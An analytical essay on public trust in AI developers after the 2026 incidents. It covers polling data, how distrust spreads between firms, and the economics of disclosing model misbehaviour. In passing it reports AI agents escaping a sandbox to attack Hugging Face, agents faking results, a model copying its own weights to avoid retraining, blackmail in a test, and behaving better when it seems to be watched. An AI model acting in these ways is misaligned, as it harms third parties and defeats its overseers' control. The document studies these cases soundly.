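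Critics have objected since 1988 that the theory offers no way to tell whether anyone has amplified a risk. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* sets out the objection and credits it to Arie Rip and Steve Rayner. Showing that a danger gets too much coverage requires knowing the right amount, which the theory doesn't specify. In practice, "amplified" can become a polite word for "exaggerated" and a way to dismiss people who disagree with the experts.

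Kasperson and colleagues partly anticipated this. They denied that there was a "true" risk for society to distort, and argued that public reactions were part of an event's real consequences. Assessing Three Mile Island only by its expected deaths would have missed nearly all of the damage. They also presented their work as a framework for research, not a finished theory. This is a fair defence, but it gives up much of the framework's usefulness for prediction. Research published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2001), found that the framework would need new concepts before it could predict public responses.

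How much distrust should spread from one AI developer to others depends roughly on how much an incident at one company reveals about the rest. It is reasonable to distrust Anthropic because of how OpenAI's agents behaved, since developers train their agents in similar ways, but much less reasonable to distrust it because of what OpenAI's staff did.

### Who pays for a careless company

When distrust spreads across the industry, each company has less financial reason to be careful. Suppose five equal-sized developers compete, and an incident at any one of them would cost the industry $100 million in lost business. One developer could prevent an incident by spending $30 million, which would leave the industry $70 million better off. But if the public blames all five equally, that developer would lose only $20 million from the incident. It would save $10 million by letting the incident happen,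 while its four rivals would lose $80 million between them.

More generally, if a share *s* of the loss falls on the responsible company alone and all *n* companies split the rest equally, then

responsible company's loss = total loss × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

In this example, the precaution is worthwhile for the company once *s* exceeds one-eighth, so the public doesn't have to distinguish between companies very well. But most precautions guard against incidents that might never happen. If the chance of the incident is 50%, the precaution is still worthwhile for the industry as a whole, but it is worthwhile for the company only if *s* exceeds one-half.

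A developer that earns trust by being careful also shares the benefit with four rivals that did nothing, and can still lose that trust because of an incident it had no power to prevent. Developers still have a legal incentive to be careful, because lawsuits and investigations mostly fall on the company responsible. Alabama, for example, sent its subpoena to OpenAI.

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to supervise each other. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. AI developers could do something similar. A careful developer could instead accept outside checks that the others refuse, but this would set it apart only if the public noticed.

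Some evidence suggests that distrust spreads less between companies than between algorithms. In a study of 299 people by Longoni and colleagues, participants expected less failure from a second company after one company made a mistake (4.21) than from a second algorithm after one algorithm made a mistake (5.14). The result for companies was about the same as for individual people. Participants attributed the company's mistake mostly to human decisions, and Longoni and colleagues think this is why it spread less. The study did not test companies whose product is AI, so polls that ask about AI developers by name are a more direct test.

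An incident at OpenAI may also be especially damaging to the rest of the industry, because many people see the maker of ChatGPT as the typical AI company. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a scandal spreads further when the company is typical of its category, as in the example of a scandal over Burger King's meat damaging Wendy's.

The way people describe an incident could affect which companies lose trust. If people say that an AI went rogue, the developer may get some leniency while distrust spreads to every other AI, but more of the blame stays with the developer if they say it failed to contain its models. After an incident, the developer therefore has an interest in people blaming the AI, while its careful rivals have an interest in people blaming the developer.

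## What polls recorded before and after the 2026 incidents

Pollsters asked Americans about AI throughout 2026, but they rarely asked the same question before and after 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. When they did, the answers hardly changed. Worry about AI seems to have risen in September instead, after a series of warnings from industry insiders.

Nearly all of these questions are about AI in general or AI companies as a group. The answers can show whether opinion turned against the technology, but not whether OpenAI lost more trust than developers uninvolved in the break-in.

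### The repeated questions

The best before-and-after comparison comes from two YouGov polls. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,604 American citizens between 29 May and 1 June. YouGov (2026) put two of the same questions to another 1,559 between 25 and 27 July, starting four days after OpenAI's admission.

Quinnipiac University asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and the answers changed little (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). Since March, Ipsos has asked Americans for Reuters whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. The share answering "negative" reached its highest level so far in September (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

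| Answer | Before 21 July | After 21 July | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 65% (29 May–1 June) | 63% (25–27 July) | No |
| I don't trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | 75% (29 May–1 June) | 73% (25–27 July) | No |
| I trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | 7% (29 May–1 June) | 11% (25–27 July) | Probably |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | Much the same (released 30 March) | 53% (released 30 September) | Unlikely |
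| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | | 36% (August), 39% (17–20 September) | No |

A poll's margin of error applies to a single result. A change between two polls is less certain, because chance affects both:

margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was the same, the margin for the change between them is about 4.2 points, so a 3-point rise could easily be chance. September's figure was also the highest since March, which is only weak further evidence of a real rise. If Ipsos asked once a month and opinion never changed, September would still have had a one-in-seven chance of giving the highest figure of the seven months.

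The timing is a bigger problem because both polls came after OpenAI's admission, so the rise between them can't be an immediate reaction to it. The rise could be a delayed reaction, or a response to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, to the fourth incident that Anthropic reported on 9 September, or to something else.

The share of people who trusted AI to make ethical decisions rose by four points between YouGov's polls before and after 21 July. This is the only change that probably exceeds sampling error, since the margin for a change between such small percentages is about three points, and it is the opposite of what Slovic's principle predicts. I wouldn't conclude that the break-in made people trust AI more. Anyone who compares enough answers will find one that has moved by chance, and some people probably hadn't heard the news yet.

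The YouGov polls are still evidence against a sudden collapse in trust. Even allowing for the margin of error, the share of people who distrusted AI's ethics or thought it was advancing too quickly could have risen by at most two or three points.

### Misleading comparisons

Differences in wording can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. YouGov (2026) reported in early May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. This figure isn't directly comparable with July's 63%, which would suggest an eight-point fall in concern after the most serious AI incident on record. The early May answers add up to 100% with nobody undecided, whereas 12% chose "don't know" three weeks later. Excluding undecided respondents, the figures are 71% in early May, 74% around the start of June and 71% in late July.

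In September, a poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Almost nobody was undecided, so the fair comparison is with YouGov's 71% in July. The two organisations worded the question and recruited people differently, so the lower figure does not show that concern fell.

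Comparing polls can be similarly misleading in October, when ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority had a negative view. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a month earlier, only 39% gave a negative answer, but half called AI's impact neither positive nor negative. A question that leaves less room for a middle answer could produce a negative majority even if nobody had changed their mind.

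Other well-known surveys were too early to show any effect of the July news. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,119 adults in February for its main report of the year. CBS News (2026) interviewed 2,064 in mid-May. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) finished its survey on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's admission. In August, Pew published results from another 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026), but it may have surveyed them before 21 July.

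The largest change in any of the American surveys has the same problem. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. In a national survey of ordinary size, an eight-point rise is too large to be sampling error, but a four-point fall could be. Gallup's article doesn't give the months of the survey, though, and many things besides the incidents could have changed people's minds over a year. The 2026 figure for harm is also close to the 40% that Gallup recorded in 2023, so part of the rise reverses an earlier improvement.

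### Explanations for the small changes

Trust may have been too low to fall much further. In February, 58% of Americans already had little or no trust in AI, according to YouGov (2026). In September, 45% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little, and 24% had some or a lot.

This floor effect can explain only part of the result, because more than half of those respondents could still have given a lower answer. In the August Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of people had not called AI's impact negative, so a large rise in negative answers was possible there too. An industry's reputation can also be worse than this. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

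A floor can also hide a change in how strongly people feel. Someone who distrusted AI in May and was furious about it by August would have given YouGov the same answer both times. Quinnipiac's four-step question about company leaders would detect such a change better, if the pollster keeps asking it.

Low awareness is probably a better explanation for late July. The story was a few days old and was about an attack on a company that most people have no reason to know. By comparison, 69% of respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had been following news of AI companies' own appeals to slow down. A warning that AI might kill everyone is easier to understand than an account of stolen credentials and sandboxes.

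Many people who dislike AI also have reasons unrelated to safety tests. In June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% worried about someone in their household losing a job to AI. YouGov found in May that 74% of people who were very worried about such job losses were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried at all. The worry may not have caused the pessimism, since people who are gloomy about AI in general will expect it to take jobs too. Still, jobs are a plausible explanation for Gallup's results. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%.

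Data centres are another source of hostility. In the poll that ended on 1 June, 48% of Americans thought new data centres were bad for the country and 22% thought they were good, while 60% opposed one in their own community. Lange notes that noise from their construction had angered neighbours and put pressure on politicians before the November elections. Polls that find AI has become less popular may partly be measuring opposition to data centres.

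Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also points to a more general distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". People who hold that belief already think badly of AI companies and may learn nothing new from a failed security test.

### The September warnings

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over concerns that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, repeated the warning and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

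Several pollsters asked about AI soon afterwards. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of those polled saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern in a poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar rise in Britain in the same week.

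If the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is real, these warnings explain it better than the July break-in does, because they came between the August and September polls. Coxon's resignation may have been especially persuasive, because a warning is more believable from someone who has given up a job. But the resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the calls for a slowdown came so close together that a monthly poll can't separate their effects. The break-in may also have contributed by making the warnings seem less far-fetched.

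Fear of extinction is different from distrust of a company. Someone could believe Hubinger's estimate and trust Anthropic more because its staff say such things in public. Another person might ask why the company keeps building the technology. Lange reports that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, which suggests that the second reaction is more common.

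The warnings also affected some groups more than others. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but has barely changed among conservatives, moving from 45% to 44%. Gallup, by contrast, found that trust in businesses fell most among Republicans, the most trusting group in 2025, dropping from 41% to 35%.

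The liberal and conservative figures look like the widening gap that confirmatory bias predicts, while the Republican figures fit the rival prediction that people with the most trust lose the most. Neither comparison is a proper test, because the first covers three years, the second covers one, and party allegiance is only a rough guide to people's earlier views of AI developers. Donald Trump's opposition to a slowdown may also have influenced what Republicans told pollsters in September.

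Quinnipiac published its poll at the end of September, after all of these warnings, but found little change from March. This is probably because it asked about harm in people's "day-to-day lives", and someone who fears a catastrophe may still find a chatbot useful for writing emails. When Quinnipiac asked about the threat to human survival, 73% were very or somewhat concerned.

### Use of AI kept growing

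AI use has grown even as approval has fallen. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November 2025, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same months. In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026), 24% of Americans said they often used AI tools, up from 17% the previous autumn.

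Most or all of this growth came before the break-in, so it isn't evidence that users ignored the news, but it does show that use can grow while opinion worsens. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported both trends in March, and Gallup found that the young adults who have adopted AI have also turned against it faster than older people. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

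One reason for the difference is that the people most hostile to AI already use it little. YouGov (2026) found in March that 39% of regular users expected AI to have mostly or entirely positive effects on society and 26% expected negative ones. Among people who had never used AI or seen anyone use it, 2% expected positive effects and 60% expected negative ones. If an incident makes non-users angrier, developers' usage figures won't reflect it.

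Users apparently reacted to one piece of company news in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the two argued publicly about it. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon, and uninstalls of ChatGPT reportedly jumped by 295% in a day.

If that figure is right, nearly four times as many people removed the app as on the previous day. This is still weak evidence, because a percentage rise doesn't show how many people left, what share of ChatGPT's users they were, or whether they came back. If few people remove the app on a normal day, a small number of extra removals can produce a large percentage rise.

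### Company conduct and model misbehaviour

The uninstalls suggest that a company's choices might influence people more than its models' behaviour does. Polls suggest the same. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News (2026) found that in May, 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. However, 71% also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine.

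These answers describe what worries people, which may differ from what changes their minds. If someone already believes that OpenAI wants power, another story about its ambition adds little to that view, but a story about agents that attack a company without being told to could surprise them.

Apart from any difference in conduct, the Pentagon deal and the break-in also differed in whether customers had an obvious alternative to ChatGPT. Customers who objected to the deal could switch to Claude, because Anthropic had publicly taken the opposite side. Those who left over the Hugging Face attack had no such obvious choice, since Anthropic admitted nine days later that its own models had broken into real systems. Deleting ChatGPT made less sense as a response to a problem that both companies shared.

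The deal also divided people. In YouGov's March poll, 44% said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% said the military should be able to use them as it wished. Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. OpenAI's decision may therefore have improved some people's opinion of the company while others were deleting its app. Hardly anyone would admire a company for losing control of its agents, so a comparison of net effects could favour either explanation.

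A company's conduct probably matters more to most people than its model's misbehaviour, if only because they find it easier to judge a decision than a model. But the Hugging Face story was partly about conduct, especially after the June alert became public in August. An experiment could separate the effects of the two by giving everyone the same account of a break-in and changing only whether the company had ignored a warning.

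### What a better study would need

A study of a real incident should question the same people before and after it. Two separate samples differ by chance even if nobody has changed their mind, so a pollster would need about 4,100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 36% to 39% in the share with negative views. If the same people answered both times, and 8% became negative while 5% stopped being negative, about 1,100 would be enough.

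Nobody knows when the next incident will happen, so pollsters need to have asked a first round of questions already. Annenberg's panel came very close to providing a before-and-after comparison. Its survey in June and July repeated questions from February and March, with 93% retention, and found that 39% of people expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, while 18% expected it to be positive. Asking the same people again in late July would have given two readings before the admission and one after it. The two earlier readings would show whether opinion was already getting worse.

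Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) may already contain some evidence. Its survey ran from 5 July to 1 August, so researchers could compare people who answered before 21 July with those who answered later. However, early respondents may differ from late ones, and Rutgers recruited volunteers to fill quotas instead of drawing a random sample. Earlier rounds of the survey would help show how much early and late respondents usually differ.

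The questions also need to name companies. A study could ask about trust in OpenAI, in a developer with no known incident, and in a large company outside AI. If trust fell only for OpenAI, that would suggest people blamed the company. A fall for both developers would suggest distrust had spread to other AI developers, and a fall for all three would suggest people had become more pessimistic about business in general. Separate questions about competence, honesty and concern for the public would show which kind of trust had changed. A scale from 0 to 10 could record further drops among critics better than a yes-or-no question, though some critics would already be at 0.

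The survey should also ask people whether they had heard of the incident and which company was responsible, but only at the end, because asking earlier would tell them about it. People who had heard of it will follow the news more closely than those who hadn't, and may have had stronger opinions to begin with. The study therefore has to compare how much each group's opinions changed, and an experiment that randomly assigns who reads about the incident would be a useful check.

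Finally, the second round of polling has to come quickly. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, so pollsters had only nine days to measure a reaction to OpenAI's admission alone. YouGov's late July poll fell within those nine days, but pollsters would still have needed a later round to find out whether the reaction grew as more people heard the news.

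## Whether developers should publish the misbehaviour they find

Anthropic could probably have kept its first three real incidents quiet, since the victims it contacted hadn't noticed them. It published the incidents anyway, which gave people who already distrusted AI companies another reason to distrust them.

If bad news reduces trust more than good news raises it, the developer that tests most and publishes most may look worst. Suppose two developers' models both misbehave in 2% of test runs. One developer runs 1,000 tests and publishes 20 cases, while the other runs 100 and publishes two. The models are equally dangerous, but the first developer has published ten times as many alarming cases as the second, and a developer that runs no tests would have none to publish.

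### The cost of being caught

A developer that cares only about its reputation has to weigh a certain cost against a larger one that may never arrive. Publishing pays when

cost of publishing < chance of exposure × cost of being caught hiding

Suppose that publishing a finding would cost a developer $10 million in lost business, and that being caught hiding it would cost $40 million. Hiding it would then cost $4 million on average if the chance of exposure were 10%, and $20 million if it were 50%. Publishing is cheaper when the chance of exposure is above 25%, which is the cost of publishing divided by the cost of being caught.

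The power plant experiments support the assumption that a failed cover-up does more harm than an admission, but nobody has measured either harm for an AI developer. The chance of exposure is also easy to underestimate, because it grows with time and with the number of people who know. A secret with a 10% chance of coming out each year has a 27% chance of coming out within three years. If each person who knows independently has a 1% chance of leaking the finding, the chance that at least one of 29 people leaks it is above 25%. At Cruise, far more than 29 people knew about the dragging.

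Real incidents are more likely to become public than test findings, because the victim has its own records. A purely selfish developer would therefore admit break-ins and withhold results like those of Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Since Anthropic published that experiment, it must have expected some other benefit, such as publicity, influence over policy or a reputation for candour.

The comparison also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If publishing costs the developer $10 million but helps other companies avoid $30 million of damage, it is worth doing overall even when there is no chance of exposure. When the chance of exposure is below 25%, the developer is better off staying silent, even though the public would be better off if it published.

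Publishing can also do harm by informing rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only by revealing how far its research has got. A rival sometimes responds by investing sooner. If the laboratory warns only to make a shared accident less likely, its warnings still lower the expected risk, because it would keep quiet whenever they didn't. This is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory gains something else from warning. Under some conditions, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but also makes a rival more likely to speed up after each one.

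### Why silence is hard to interpret

Economists have an argument that would resolve the dilemma. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981. Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows its risk score, from 0 (safest) to 100, which it can prove but can't fake. All scores are equally common. If everyone stays silent, the public assumes an average score of 50, so any developer with a lower score gains by publishing it. The developers still silent must then have scores above 50, so the public assumes an average of 75, and those between 50 and 75 publish. This "unraveling" continues until the public assumes that any developer still silent has the worst possible score.

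The argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a developer has a score to hide. Dye showed this in 1985 for companies that may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose only three-quarters of developers have tested their models. Unraveling now stops at a score of about 67:

- Half of all developers have tested and scored below 67, and they publish.
- A quarter have tested and scored above 67. They stay silent, with an average score of 83.
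- A quarter never tested. They are silent too, and their average is 50.

The silent developers average 67, so a developer with a score of 80 looks better if it says nothing. Silence hides a bad score better when fewer developers test. If only half had tested, unraveling would stop at a score of about 59.

Even this assumes that people treat silence with the right amount of suspicion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets little feedback of this kind about AI developers, because it usually doesn't find out what they withheld.

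Requiring developers to publish the misbehaviour they find can discourage them from looking for it. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) compare firms that must disclose what they learn about a product's risks with firms that may withhold it. A firm that can withhold a bad result has more to gain from testing, so it tests more, and the public learns of more good results but fewer bad ones. Either rule can be better for society. The two rules have the same effect if firms must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, because customers then have no reason to care about the risk.

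A duty to publish would probably discourage testing less in AI than in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Firms in their model learn how harmful a product is but can't make it safer, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model or restrict its access, so it has a reason to test even if it must publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell also note that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if a government could perfectly control how much firms test. A developer could come closer to this by announcing its tests in advance and publishing every result, including from tests that found nothing, so that a missing result would be suspicious.

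### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

Developers most routinely disclose misbehaviour in the system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how they tested it. The card for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, reported that the model had tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) when researchers led it to believe that a hostile group would retrain it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites this as one of several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

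A card that reports embarrassing results may still omit worse ones. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes how someone with things to hide can gain by reporting some unfavourable evidence, because an honest person would report it too and the audience is less sceptical of honest people's claims.

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports go further than system cards by arguing for a conclusion that others can challenge. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. The next report, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, states that the company removed text that could help people misuse the model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough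 public benefit. Internal testers and some outside reviewers could read the removed passages, and Anthropic asked them whether the cuts were justified.

In March, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed the January break-in by an early version of the model.

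In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on whether AI could automate research, and judged that part of it did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. When a developer publishes a critical review like this, readers have more reason to believe the next favourable one.

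Outside review isn't yet routine, however. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust that could request a review of Anthropic's August report had not done so. That report covered events up to 15 July, two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins.

OpenAI's disclosures after the Hugging Face attack were incident reports, which are harder to plan. Its technical report was 37 pages long, and the review by METR and Redwood Research was 91. METR had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the terms of the review excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone of its text after OpenAI commented on it. The review is therefore much better evidence about what the agents did than about how well OpenAI responded.

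A joint assessment could protect careful developers from looking worst. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Avoiding comparisons keeps a company from being singled out because it searched harder for misbehaviour, but it also means the most careful company gets no special credit.

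The arrangement had the same weakness as voluntary disclosure in general, because any company could leave without public notice before approving the release of its private information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents faking results, escaping tests or otherwise acting against users' intentions. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

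### Reactions to OpenAI's disclosure

Many people in the industry thought OpenAI's first statement disclosed too little. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the attack. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival, asked for a detailed transcript, partly to see how the model had justified its behaviour. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, expected such events to become much more common and said the whole industry had to prepare.

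One argument for publishing is that withholding a finding endangers everyone who could have used it. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a third-party product for managing software packages. Any other developer that relied on a similar product to isolate its agents needed to know that the agents could use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that he met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. In the companies' joint announcement, published by OpenAI, he said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Delangue's business depends on openness, since it hosts models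 that anyone can download, but it had also just been harmed by gaps in OpenAI's knowledge of its own test.

Other critics thought OpenAI had disclosed enough, but for the wrong reasons. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement a "PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, observed that both companies came out of it looking good. OpenAI got to display a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face got to promote open collaboration.

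Platformer, a newsletter whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic, called the idea that the incident was a marketing stunt ridiculous. It pointed out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked a partner, and the police were involved. It gave more weight to the suggestion that OpenAI benefited from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit outweighed the damage.

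The order in which the facts came out partly supports the critics. The July statement described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models. The public learned only in late August that a team had noticed agents breaking the rules in May. But OpenAI may not have pieced this together by July, and its August account is hard to explain as advertising. OpenAI admitted there that the monitors it used elsewhere were not running on the test, and estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

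Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* that hype about danger has badly damaged trust in AI. He says much of the hype came from leading companies that wanted their technology to seem extraordinarily powerful. His main example is the television programme *60 Minutes*, whose coverage of Anthropic's blackmail experiment left many viewers thinking that the behaviour had arisen naturally, when skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model.

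Ng is right about the missing context, and he doesn't object to such tests or to honest talk about harm. His claim about the cause of distrust is weaker. He cites an Edelman survey in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, compared with 10% and 54% in China. The two countries differ in too many ways for this gap to show how warnings from AI companies affected trust. His objection to the blackmail coverage also doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, which no researcher had set up.

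### Experiments on disclosing AI use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who describe how they use and safeguard their models internally can earn more trust than those who reveal nothing. The best-known experiments on disclosure and AI seem to suggest the opposite. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI in their work.

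Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust dropped by 16% when a professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%. Trust still fell when people were told that a person had checked the AI's work or that AI had only done the proofreading. Even frequent users of AI reacted this way. According to the summary by Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that using AI makes the work seem less legitimate.

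These experiments show that disclosure reduces trust. Schilke and Reimann also found that exposure by someone else reduced it even more. But they didn't measure how likely exposure was, and the choice between publishing and hiding depends on that. If disclosure reduced a client's trust by 20% and exposure reduced it by 40%, a designer who cared only about trust should disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above one-half.

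A developer that reports misbehaviour also discloses something more serious than a professor who admits to grading with AI, which students may see as a shortcut. The report reveals a danger, but it also shows that the developer was looking for it and may help readers protect themselves. That gives readers a reason for gratitude that the students lacked. But an AI that attacks strangers is much worse news than a professor's shortcut, so the loss of trust could easily be larger. To measure how publishing affects trust, researchers would have to describe the same misbehaviour to everyone and vary whether the developer published it, an outsider exposed it, or the developer had never looked for it.

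### Context, rates, remedies and timing

Developers can't control what journalists take from a report, but they can make the important facts hard to leave out. The report on Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low, but NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, left that out. A developer that reports a blackmail rate from an invented scenario should say in the same sentence that the scenario was invented and left the model few alternatives, because journalists who quote the rate won't include an explanation from an appendix.

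More context doesn't necessarily produce more trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no notice about AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice explained what the AI had done, said that a human editor had reviewed the article and told readers where to report errors. It lowered trust and subscriptions, while the one-line notice did neither. Yet about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed notice, and readers who saw it checked the article's sources most often. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few participants. Still, a reader who trusts less and checks more isn't obviously worse off. A short statement from a developer, with a link to the details, may suit both readers who want them and readers who don't.

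Publishing rates avoids penalising developers who test more. The two invented developers with 20 cases and two cases both have a rate of 2%, and a reader who sees the number of tests will not mistake more testing for a more dangerous model. The rate also has to be measured under the conditions that readers care about. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This result is more relevant to a customer than the behaviour of a research model without those safeguards. But OpenAI measured the drop after the incident, on a test it designed itself, and readers need the starting rate to know how much danger remains.

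Remedies are more convincing when they are specific enough for someone to catch the company breaking them. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An investigator could check this against the records after the next incident, unlike a promise to take safety more seriously. The rule is also a policy, the kind of good news that raised trust most in White and Eiser's studies. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, which delayed its work and cost it money, and so was harder to dismiss as talk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's account still left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the company had encouraged the agents'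 behaviour.

In deciding when to publish, developers have to trade speed against accuracy. OpenAI said in its first statement that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR's findings contradicted this five weeks later. An early account will contain errors like this one, and each correction brings more news coverage. The day after the full reports came out, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described an attack "much larger than previously believed".

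Waiting for a complete account would have been worse than publishing early findings, because Hugging Face and other possible victims needed to know at once. A first statement can reduce the later damage by separating what the company has confirmed from what it is guessing, and by giving a date for the next report. OpenAI called its July findings preliminary but gave no date for the full report beyond "in the coming weeks". Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points. The contrast made OpenAI look evasive.

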